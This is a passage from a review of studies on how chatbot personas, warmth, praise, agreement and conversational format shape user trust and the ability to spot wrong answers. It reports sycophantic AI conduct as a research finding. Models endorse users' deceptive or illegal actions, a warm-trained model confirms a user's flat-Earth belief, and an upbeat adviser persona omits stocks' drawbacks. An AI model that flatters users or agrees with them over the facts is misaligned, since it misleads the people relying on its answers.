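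The average may also hide differences between countries. Human-like design raised self-reported trust in Brazil. In Japan, the version with the human name, picture and style but without the sociable behaviour lowered self-reported trust and made people less inclined to use AI again. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with human-like machines and quicker to notice when they seem inauthentic.

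These national results are much less certain than the overall one. Each country had only about 100 people per version. The researchers, who describe the analysis as exploratory, compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. Of those 108 comparisons, about five would appear significant by chance even if the design had no effect. The reversal in Japan needs testing in a larger study before it could justify designing different personas for different countries.

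### Professional roles

A professional role implies expertise, so it should affect perceived competence more directly than a name does. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), 285 American adults judged financial advice that varied in style and source label. The expert label was most clearly associated with how knowledgeable participants thought the source was, while style was associated more broadly with their views of the message and its safety. Trust was the strongest correlate of their intention to rely on the advice. An expert label can improve calibration only if the labelled advice is better. Putting the label on an ordinary chatbot changes users' opinion of its advice without improving the advice.

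Users also infer a role from writing style alone. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) compared two versions of a chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. The scientific version used statistics and technical terms, calling filtered coffee "less atherogenic" than boiled coffee. The friendly version used jokes and emojis, and said filtered coffee was less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels". When 70 people chose roles to describe the chatbot, "health expert" made up 28 of the 42 choices for the scientific version and 11 of the 44 for the friendly one. They more often saw the friendly version as an online health influencer.

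In the main experiment, 57 people from the European Union and the United Kingdom went through one version of the conversation. It had three exchanges, and one of the chatbot's replies contained a factual error. Each reply linked to two accurate source pages. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers expected the scientific persona to discourage people from checking the sources and so make them agree with the chatbot more often, including when it was wrong.

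The persona made no significant difference to how often people agreed with the chatbot, how many questions they answered correctly or how much they trusted it. But each person saw only one wrong reply, so there were only about 28 judgements of wrong replies per persona. With so few, overreliance would have to differ between personas by about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. The experiment was designed well for measuring calibration but was too small to detect a moderate effect.

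Degachi and colleagues did find that participants loaded source pages more often with the friendly persona, as predicted, although two-thirds opened no source at all. Participants did not open significantly more distinct links with that persona, so some of the extra page loads came from returning to the same pages. Those with low health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) seemed to check more with the scientific persona, perhaps because they found its answers harder to understand.

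These findings are fragile because only 17 participants had low health literacy, the statistical model estimated 18 coefficients from 57 people, and four people who each loaded source pages more than 20 times had a large influence on the results. The extra checking did not measurably improve accuracy.

A more promising idea in the paper is to vary the persona with the system's confidence, so that its manner encourages users to check doubtful answers. Unlike a fixed persona, this would give users information about each answer. It would work only if the system's confidence tracked its accuracy and the change in manner led users to check. If the reversal among people with low health literacy is real, the same change could encourage some users to check and discourage others.

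### Personality traits

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits: conscientiousness, agreeableness, extraversion, openness and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious or upset). In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) used GPT-4 to rewrite chatbot answers to show a high or low level of one trait. The answers listed sights in Iceland, gave a recipe for garlic lemon spaghetti and summarised the plot of the film *Song of the Sea*. Each of 190 participants read three screenshots, one with a high level of a trait, one with a low level and one unaltered, and rated the information's credibility from 1 to 7.

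| Trait | Credibility when low | Credibility when high |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 3.85 | 5.57 |
| Agreeableness | 3.81 | 4.83 |
| Extraversion | 5.34 | 4.71 |
| Neuroticism | 5.20 | 4.58 |
| Openness | 5.06 | 4.87 (no significant difference) |

Conscientiousness had the largest effect, but it also added information to the answers. The highly conscientious answers averaged 208 words, compared with 141 for the least conscientious. The conscientious recipe gave exact quantities and timings, while the careless one included the instruction to boil the spaghetti "'till it's not crunchy". The credibility scale included a question about completeness, so participants had good reason to rate the fuller answer higher, and it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from the impression of a careful character.

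The neurotic answers added worries about each step of the recipe and ended sentences with "okay?" or "right?". Byeon and colleagues recommend that designers maintain credibility by avoiding language that suggests uncertainty or concern. That is reasonable when the worry is only part of the character. But if a chatbot expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong, removing the doubt would make its answers more credible and its mistakes harder for users to spot. The experiment did not compare right and wrong answers, so it can't show which traits help users spot mistakes.

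Personality had weaker effects in a live conversation. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked for three minutes with a chatbot that asked them to donate to a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight versions, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give. Neither their donations nor their general trust in the chatbot differed significantly between versions, though their ratings of its competence did.

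When the researchers analysed the three traits separately, people trusted the pessimistic chatbots 0.22 points less than the optimistic ones and rated them 0.37 points less competent. Rational chatbots scored 0.36 points higher on competence than emotional ones. Authority had no effect on trust, but in a separate test only 59% of people correctly identified whether the chatbot was authoritative or submissive, and only about 24% did so for the optimistic, submissive versions. The lack of an effect is therefore weak evidence of how a clearly authoritative persona would affect trust.

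The donations show why a correlation between trust and behaviour can mislead designers. Across participants, each extra point of trust was associated with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of competence with €0.92 more. The pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more per person than the optimistic ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance, although these correlations implied that they would raise about €0.55 less. Genç and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic chatbots made people feel worse, which made them more willing to give. A donation has no correct answer, so the experiment measured persuasion and could not measure calibration.

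Some designers let users choose a chatbot's personality. In Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues' *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people used sliders to adjust eight aspects of a chatbot's personality as they talked to it about stress, a nightmare or a difficult team project. They reported greater trust and saw the chatbot as more human-like. Users will probably like a chatbot more if they can adjust its personality, but the sliders don't help them judge whether its advice is sound.

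### An extraverted financial adviser

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, compared people's ratings of two chatbot personas with the quality of the decisions people made after using them. The 31 participants in this part of the study played investors with set preferences, such as stable returns and regular dividends. They discussed four stocks with each of two chatbot advisers, then ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in them. A financial expert had already scored how well each stock suited the investor's preferences.

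The researchers called one adviser extraverted and the other conscientious, but the two differed on all five personality traits. The extraverted adviser was also agreeable, open, and low in conscientiousness and neuroticism, while the conscientious adviser was the opposite on each trait.

Participants' rankings had an average correlation of 0.26 with the expert's after talking to the conscientious adviser and 0.12 after talking to the extraverted one (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Yet participants were more willing to use the extraverted adviser (5.46 out of 7, against 4.89). They also felt more content about relying on it (5.24 against 4.71), but only in the subset where both advisers had correctly identified most of the investor's preferences. The reported averages imply that this subset contained 17 people. Among all participants, this kind of trust did not differ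 significantly between the advisers. Ratings of the advisers' knowledge of the stocks did not differ significantly in either group.

Takayanagi and colleagues collected participants' ratings and also compared their rankings with an expert's, so they could see whether trust and decision quality moved in the same direction. They appear to have moved in opposite directions. If a company had chosen between these two personas by asking users which they preferred, it would have picked the one that led to worse decisions.

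The evidence that its guidance was worse is suggestive but inconclusive. The researchers did not report a statistical test of the difference between the two correlations. With four stocks, the correlations for random rankings would have a standard deviation of about 0.58. At roughly 30 rankings per adviser, a gap of 0.14 is about one standard error, so it could easily arise by chance.

In the transcripts, the extraverted adviser used significantly more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones. The researchers read the conversations and found that it emphasised a stock's strengths and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious adviser gave a more balanced account. The persona therefore changed the evidence participants received as well as the tone, so rewriting the extraverted adviser's answers in a sober style would not restore the missing drawbacks.

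Extraversion reduced credibility in Byeon's experiment but made people more willing to use the adviser in the financial adviser study. Byeon's participants judged the information in a screenshot, while the investors had long conversations with the adviser and said whether they would use it again. People may enjoy talking to a lively chatbot without finding its information more credible. The financial persona was also agreeable and calm, and both traits raised credibility in Byeon's study.

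A parallel study with 29 other participants suggests that people can struggle to tell good advice from bad even without a charming persona to hide the difference. It compared two advisers with no assigned personality, only one of which knew the investor's preferences. Knowing them raised the correlation between participants' stock rankings and the expert's from 0.11 to 0.31. The correlation was 0.48 when the adviser had understood most of the preferences correctly, but −0.23 when it had misunderstood them, meaning that participants tended to favour the wrong stocks. Yet participants rated the two advisers about the same on every measure except how well they provided financial knowledge.

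## Warmth, praise and agreement

The extraverted financial adviser sounded cheerful and also left out the drawbacks of the stocks it discussed. Chatbots that people call warm often mix features in this way, including friendly wording, praise and agreement. Friendly wording gives a reply a friendly tone, through emojis or phrases such as "I'd be happy to help". Praise is a favourable remark about the user, such as "great question". Agreement means siding with the user's opinion. A designer can add friendly wording or praise without changing any claim about the topic, so both are part of presentation. Agreement changes the evidential content, because a chatbot that sides with the user gives a different answer from one that doesn't.

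Researchers often group warmth, praise and agreement together as sycophancy, which *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tendency of language models to "excessively agree with, flatter, or validate users". These behaviors tend to increase or decrease together. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) scored chatbots' agreement and flattery separately on 30 tasks, and a more sycophantic version of the chatbots scored higher on both in every task. Comparing an ordinary chatbot with a sycophantic one therefore can't show which behavior affected users.

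Agreement also makes calibration harder, because people reasonably become more confident when someone else reaches the same answer independently. In an invented example, a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, a chatbot is right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 56% of the questions, and 86% of those shared answers are right. If the chatbot instead always adopts the user's view, only 60% of their shared answers are right. If it gives in on half of their disagreements, 69% are right. A user who can't tell these three chatbots apart may find their agreement equally reassuring.

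### Friendly wording on right and wrong answers

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested friendly wording directly. Its 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. The questions were ones that real chatbots often get wrong, and the wrong answers came from common mistakes in search results.

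Some participants saw neutral answers and others saw warm rewrites of the same answers. The warm version opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. It combined friendly wording with a little praise, but it couldn't agree with participants' opinions because they hadn't stated any. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, so even the neutral one seemed fairly warm.

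The table shows the estimated effect of the warm version on whether participants agreed with the chatbot and whether they chose the correct option. The odds of agreeing are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing. Adding 0.72 to the logarithm of the odds roughly doubles them.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 0.72 | 2.1 | .030 |
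| Agreed with a right answer | 0.66 | 1.9 | .057 |
| Agreed, all answers | 0.47 | 1.6 | .077 |
| Chose the correct option when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | .347 |
| Chose the correct option, all answers | 0.18 | 1.2 | .225 |

Yazan and his co-authors conclude that warmth increases overreliance by making people agree specifically with wrong answers. They suggest that when participants found conflicting information online and were unsure what to believe, the friendly tone led them to side with the chatbot. But the effect on right answers was almost the same size. One p-value was just below the .05 cut-off and the other just above it, which is not evidence that the two effects differ.

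Similar increases for right and wrong answers are what a lower threshold for agreeing would produce. If warmth had made people worse at telling answers apart, agreement with wrong answers should have risen clearly more than agreement with right ones. An interaction test would compare the two effects directly, by fitting one model to all the answers:

log-odds of agreeing = a + b × warm + c × right + d × (warm × right)

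In this model, "warm" is 1 for the warm chatbot and 0 for the neutral one, and "right" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect of warmth is b on wrong answers and b + d on right answers. A clearly negative d would mean that warmth reduced people's sensitivity, while a d close to zero, with a narrow margin of error, would suggest that only their threshold changed.

Yazan and colleagues fitted a model of this kind without the last term. Their separate estimates imply a d of about −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.0 to +0.9 if the two estimates are treated as independent. Participants' log-odds of agreeing were 1.12 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so the data are compatible with warmth either removing most of their ability to tell the two apart or greatly improving it. Detecting a d of −0.3 would require about 4,000 participants, on the same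 rough assumption. A lower threshold is the simplest explanation of the results, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

A lower threshold can still reduce discernment, as it did in the worked example of the plain and warm assistants. Under the fitted models, a typical participant whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong would follow about 75% of the neutral chatbot's right answers and 35% of its wrong ones. For the warm chatbot, the figures are 85% and 53%, so discernment falls from 0.40 to 0.32. These percentages are uncertain, but they show why a designer can't dismiss the effect as harmless even if it is only a change of threshold.

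Overall accuracy did not change detectably. Participants answered more questions correctly when they followed more of the chatbot's right answers. Following more of its wrong answers reduced their accuracy less than might be expected, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

Another weakness of the estimates is that the models control for ratings participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answers: their trust in chatbots, their confidence in each answer and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. If the warm tone changed the ratings, controlling for them could hide or distort part of its effect. A simple comparison of how often the two groups agreed with the chatbot would be easier to interpret.

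Warmth had no detectable effect on whether participants checked other sources. They could search the web or ask other chatbots, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Whether people checked depended mostly on habit, as 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere.

Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of them counted it against the chatbot. Yazan and his co-authors infer that warmth works subconsciously. That may be right, but they didn't ask directly about tone, so participants may have noticed the warmth without thinking it worth mentioning.

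### Compliments and one-sided answers

Sun and Wang (2026) varied praise and agreement separately in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. In their experiment, 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. The complimentary version used phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", while the neutral version avoided praise and emotion. Within each version, the chatbot either asked for the user's view and then emphasised only the arguments on that side, or kept presenting both benefits and risks.

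Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed from 1 to 7, answering questions about whether its responses felt artificial, insincere or designed to please.

| | Gave both sides | Sided with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary manner | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral manner | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreeing with the user made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one seem more authentic. Many of the participants whose chatbot both complimented and agreed with them were suspicious of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". When the chatbot was neutral in manner, some participants took its agreement as a compliment to their reasoning. One man thought it agreed with him because he was making good points, not because of its programming.

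Sun and Wang say that agreement raised trust when the chatbot's manner was neutral and lowered it when the manner was complimentary. Their evidence is indirect. The significant interaction between agreement and manner was in the authenticity ratings (p = .033), and they reported no direct comparison of trust between the four versions. Instead, they used mediation analysis to estimate how much of agreement's effect on trust passed through authenticity. For trust in the chatbot's competence and reliability, this indirect effect was 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale with compliments than without them. The confidence interval, from −0.37 to −0.01, only just excludes zero.

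When the chatbot took their side, people also felt less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which accounted for a gain of about 0.25 points in the same kind of trust. That gain is larger than the 0.16-point difference through authenticity, so a chatbot that flatters and agrees may still gain trust overall. Participants gave all these ratings in one questionnaire after the conversation, so the analysis can't establish that authenticity or irritation caused the change in trust. They also rated the complimentary chatbot only slightly more complimentary than the neutral one (4.97 versus 4.81).

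Opinions about self-driving cars have no correct answer, so this experiment measured trust but not calibration. Its result still matters for calibration because flattery may warn some users that a chatbot is trying to please them, a warning they don't get when it agrees in a neutral tone. Among people who began with a positive or negative view, 73% kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral, agreeing chatbot, compared with 57% after the neutral, two-sided one. Sun and Wang treat this comparison as exploratory, and the average change in opinion was no larger with the agreeing chatbot.

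*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports similar results, using separate ratings of uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive eagerness to please) and excitement. People who found a chatbot more obsequious trusted it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), and those who found it more excited trusted it more (correlations of about 0.25). Ratings of uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust, even though participants rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic far higher on it than other chatbots. These are correlations, but they suggest that people can recognise uncritical agreement without trusting the chatbot less.

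### Agreement as a reason for trust

People also ask chatbots about things they have done, and a chatbot that agrees with them tells them they were right. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions were deceptive or illegal. In three experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair their relationships.

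Participants nevertheless preferred the chatbot that took their side. The preprint of this research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that they rated its responses 9% higher in quality and had more confidence in its ability and integrity. People who have heard only that they were right have little chance to discover that the advice was poor, so they are unlikely to correct these ratings as they keep using the chatbot.

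Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that the response came from an AI counteracted the effect, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. This fits Sun and Wang's finding that people can accept agreement without flattery. Removing the compliments from a sycophantic chatbot without changing its judgements would probably leave most of the harm in place.

Removing all sycophancy from a chatbot may reduce users' trust in it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an "objective" chatbot 3.73 out of 5 for trust and an ordinary one 4.26. They also found the objective one less satisfying and less respectful. Two versions with extra sycophancy did not differ significantly from the ordinary chatbot on these measures. Ordinary chatbots may already be as agreeable as most people want. If so, a company guided by user ratings would have a reason not to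 make its chatbot more candid, but no reason to make it more flattering.

Complaints are also a poor guide to the size of the problem, because people who never notice that a chatbot has misled them will not complain. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT and found that about 1.3% reported losing trust because of sycophancy.

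### Warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, compared the effects of warmth and competence on trust. They instructed a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of each quality. They varied warmth and competence for 58 people, and for another 57 they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each person had 18 exchanges with the chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

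Raising a chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.31 points on a seven-point scale. The same change in warmth increased trust by 0.60 points, nearly all of it between the minimal and medium levels. Warmth had a larger effect on how human-like the chatbot seemed (1.31 points) than on trust, while competence had no significant effect on how human-like it seemed. This is further evidence that seeming human and seeming trustworthy are separate, as the studies of human-like personas also found.

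Cognitive empathy raised trust by about 0.5 points, whereas affective empathy had no detectable effect. But the instructions for cognitive empathy also raised ratings of the chatbot's competence by 0.80 points, and raised ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.31. Participants may therefore have trusted this chatbot more because it seemed to understand the question better, rather than because they felt it understood them.

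The large effect of competence is partly reassuring, because it suggests people notice when a chatbot is incoherent or unhelpful. However, Kadambi and colleagues collected only ratings and did not compare reactions to right and wrong answers, and a fluent wrong answer can also seem competent. Most participants were young adults around Los Angeles. They saw many versions of the chatbot in succession, which may have made the differences more noticeable than in ordinary use.

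### Training a model to be warm

The experiments so far mostly concern how people react to a warm chatbot, but warmth can also change what the chatbot says. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) further trained five language models on warm answers. The models were all released in 2024 and included GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama. To make the training examples, they instructed GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations warmer without changing the facts.

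They then tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models had higher error rates on all four tests, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. This is lower than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract, but substantial for models whose original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The difference also depended on what else the user said.

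| The user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A question alone | 7.4 |
| A question with admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| A question with sadness | 11.9 |
| A question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| A question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model responds with sympathy and confirms the false belief. The added errors therefore come partly from agreeing with users, and are most common when a user is upset or already mistaken. A sad user may especially welcome a kind reply and have less energy to check it.

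Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on direct, concise and unemotional ("cold") rewrites of the same conversations. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. This makes it less likely that further training alone caused the warm models' errors, but doesn't rule it out, because learning to be direct might improve accuracy enough to hide some of the damage.

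Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tested this alternative. They trained three smaller models on a larger set of conversations from the same source, using either the original responses or warm rewrites. On the three tests also used in the earlier study (general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine), the models' accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original responses and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. The researchers attribute most of the decline to a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

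This objection is serious but not conclusive. The experiment used models with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which may be easier to damage than the larger models in the cold-training comparison. When Shi and colleagues trained on examples that resembled the tests, the three warm models kept most of their accuracy, but their honesty fell by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. In each case, training that reserved the warm tone for emotional support gave a better result.

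Telling a model to be warm can also reduce its accuracy, even without further training. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. The same instruction improved a small Llama model's arithmetic, so the effect varies between models and tasks. To more clearly separate the effect of warmth from damage caused by training, researchers would need to train the larger models on the original responses as well as the warm and cold rewrites.

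In these studies, "warm" also means more than friendly wording. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the preprint of Ibrahim's study, includes the instructions for rewriting the responses, which call for reassurance and validation of the user's feelings as well as caring language and an informal style. A model that learns to validate users' feelings may also endorse their beliefs, although the two are different. The results therefore don't show that a few friendly words would make a model less accurate.

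The two effects of warmth multiply when they occur together. Suppose a neutral chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and people follow 35% of its wrong answers, the estimate from Yazan's experiment. They will follow 7 wrong answers. If warmth raises only the share they follow, to 53%, they will follow about 11. If it raises only the number of wrong answers, to 27, they will follow about 9. If it raises both, they will follow about 14, twice as many as with the neutral chatbot.

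This calculation combines different models and questions, so it only illustrates how the effects add up. Yazan and his co-authors kept the answers the same, and Ibrahim and her co-authors studied models without users. A fuller experiment would show people actual answers from neutral and warm models, with each set presented in both a neutral and a warm style. It could then measure each effect and test whether people notice when a warm model becomes less accurate.

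### Personalities that users can choose

Companies increasingly treat warmth as a feature of their products. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic builds models to have a "warm relationship" with users. OpenAI also lets people customise ChatGPT's personality, and published a help page about this in 2025. However, it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable" (quoted in Sun and Wang).

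When users choose an AI's personality from a menu, their choice may affect its accuracy as well as its manner. If the company creates these personalities by instructing the model, the most relevant results are for models that were told to be warm, not trained to be. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects from instructions than from training. However, when users stated false beliefs, instructions to be warm still reduced accuracy by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

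More specific instructions may avoid some of this loss. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, it did better on general knowledge than under any of their other instructions and stayed within about one point of its original score in arithmetic. But under every instruction they tried, it still gave the sycophantic answer at least 89% of the time on their sycophancy test.

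Companies would need to test each personality separately, with messages in which users are upset or state something false. Standard tests could easily miss the problem, because Ibrahim's warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was the smallest warm model, which scored lower in general knowledge and reasoning.

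## Chat compared with static text

The warm and neutral chatbots in these experiments all presented information in conversation, but the same information could have appeared in an encyclopedia entry or a news article. Presenting the same text as chat and as static text is a cleaner test of the format's effect than comparing ChatGPT with a search engine, because those two also give people different information.

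### Why a conversation might be more convincing

One explanation is social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. People usually assume that someone talking to them is trying to tell the truth, and they may extend this assumption to a chatbot that types out its reply. The review *Why we believe chatbots* similarly argues that people take politeness and responsiveness as signs of competence.

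A chatbot's reply can also seem made for the user. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar calls a chatbot's delivery "hyper-specific to your particular question". Sundar also studies the negative machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that leads people to assume machines lack human judgement and cannot detect emotions. A chatty machine may seem less mechanical and so arouse less suspicion.

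Finally, people may compare fewer sources when they use a chatbot, because it returns one answer rather than a list of pages, as a search engine does. In interviews for *When the source is a bot*, people described scrolling through Google's results and deciding which to open. With Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, some accepted the answer. One said, "It never occurred to me to go into the sources it gave." These interviews make the explanation plausible but can't show how common the behaviour is.

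These explanations have different implications for calibration. Social presence, like a fixed persona, should mostly make people more willing to agree. People who compare fewer sources see less evidence that could expose a mistake, so they should be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The same text in different formats

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) showed participants short answers to general-knowledge questions as a Wikipedia page, a recording of ChatGPT typing out the answer, or a video of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa speaking it. Half the answers were accurate and half contained errors or contradictions. For example, one answer correctly advised making loud noises when meeting a wolf, but said the purpose was to avoid being noticed.

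In two preregistered experiments with 1,222 people in total, participants found information more credible from Alexa and ChatGPT than from Wikipedia. In both experiments, they were also worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones with Alexa than with Wikipedia. The result for typed chat was weaker, as participants were not significantly worse at this with ChatGPT than with Wikipedia in the first experiment (p = .212), but were in the second (p = .029). The second result deserves more weight because the researchers had predicted it. Removing the brand names made no significant difference.

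When asked about the sources in general, participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy, but they found individual pieces of information more credible when these came from a chatbot or voice assistant.

Participants reported more social presence with ChatGPT than with Wikipedia (3.72 versus 2.49 out of 7 in the first experiment), and those who reported more of it rated the information as more credible. But the researchers measured social presence only once, after all the answers, and did not vary it separately. Accounting for social presence, enjoyment and ease of reading didn't substantially reduce the direct effect of the format. Anderl and colleagues therefore treat social presence as a possible cause that needs its own experiment.

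Tailored answers and differences in outside checking are unlikely to explain these results. Participants watched someone else's exchange with the system, so the answers weren't tailored to them, and the first experiment excluded people who looked up the information online. Both factors could still add to the effect of chat in ordinary use.

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) reports a clearer difference for typed chat. In the preregistered experiment, 405 people in Poland read four health texts presented as a news article, a ChatGPT conversation or a discussion forum. Two were true, including one explaining that vitamin C does not prevent infections. The false ones promoted urine therapy and said that 80% of patients with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated each text's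 credibility from 1 to 5.

| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Participants rated false texts as more credible in a chat than in an article, but the format made no significant difference for true texts. This looks more like a reduced ability to tell true from false than a greater willingness to agree. The ratings of true and false texts differed by about 1.2 standard deviations in the article and 0.6 in the chat.

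The chat format did worse than the article on false texts and no better on true ones, whereas the warm manner in the earlier worked example did bring a gain on true texts. If people acted on these ratings, the article would serve them better than the chat, however accurate the information was.

However, the result comes from only two false texts, and the formats differed in more than whether they were conversational. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and a username in the forum suggested health expertise. Readers may also have assumed that a news article promoting urine therapy came from a disreputable publication, in which case the article format made the false claims less credible and the chat didn't make them more so. The experiment had no plain-text version that could separate these explanations. The forum also received high ratings, which suggests that the effect is not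 limited to AI.

### A chatty health assistant and a button for checking

Liao and Sundar's experiment in *Chat but Verify* compared more and less conversational versions of the same chatbot. Its 477 participants believed they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each chose one question from a prepared set, and the assistant always gave false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

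Participants found the false information more credible when the assistant was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar conclude that the conversational style weakened the negative machine heuristic, so people were less likely to see the assistant as a mere machine. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, they emphasised social presence instead. Both could be involved, since an assistant that seems more like a person also seems less like a machine, and ratings alone can't easily separate the two effects.

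The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of four verification options:

- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that participants had to click to check the information before continuing
- a button that they could click if they wanted to check it

The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the information, which nearly half did when they had the choice. Those who checked were also less likely to accept the false claims.

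But the experiment assigned the button at random and then let participants decide whether to use it, so the comparison between people who clicked and people who didn't is not randomised. People who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to click, in which case part of their scepticism came before the click.

This problem could be large. Suppose half of the participants are suspicious and rate the answer 3 out of 7, while the other half are trusting and rate it 5. If only the suspicious participants click the button, the clickers' average will be two points lower than the non-clickers', even if clicking changes nobody's mind. The average for everyone offered the button will be 4, the same as without a button.

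A better method compares everyone offered the button with everyone who had no button, whether or not they clicked. If the button affects only the people who click it, then:

Effect of clicking = (average with the button − average without it) ÷ share who clicked

If offering the button lowered the average rating from 4.0 to 3.6 and half the people clicked, clicking would have lowered the clickers' ratings by 0.8 points. Everyone in the required-check group had to click, so comparing that whole group with the group that had no button would give a fair estimate of the effect of making people check.

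The experiment also can't show whether the button improved calibration, because every answer was false. A button that made people doubt everything would have looked as successful as one that helped them find mistakes.

### Disclaimers and text that unfolds

In two preregistered experiments in Germany, participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about buying sunscreen with nanoparticles, then read an exchange with accurate information about what these particles do and whether they are a health risk. The first experiment, with 508 people, tested a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

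The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity, but by less than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as worth considering. More than half of the participants failed a question about whether they had received information on the chatbot's sources, but excluding them did not reveal an effect. The warning icon in the health-assistant experiment and the general caution that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested also had weak effects.

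The second experiment, with 1,059 people, varied the source and format of the information. The information came either from a chatbot called ChatAI or from a human scientist, Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt, and appeared either all at once under headings or gradually as a chat with typing indicators. Participants trusted the scientist more than the chatbot (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7) and found the scientist's information more credible (5.38 against 4.96).

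Participants found the source more objective and trustworthy, and the information more credible, when the text unfolded gradually as a chat. The researchers had expected this format to make the source seem less objective, because a chat would remind people of human conversation and its biases. The format's effect on perceived objectivity did not differ significantly between the chatbot and the scientist.

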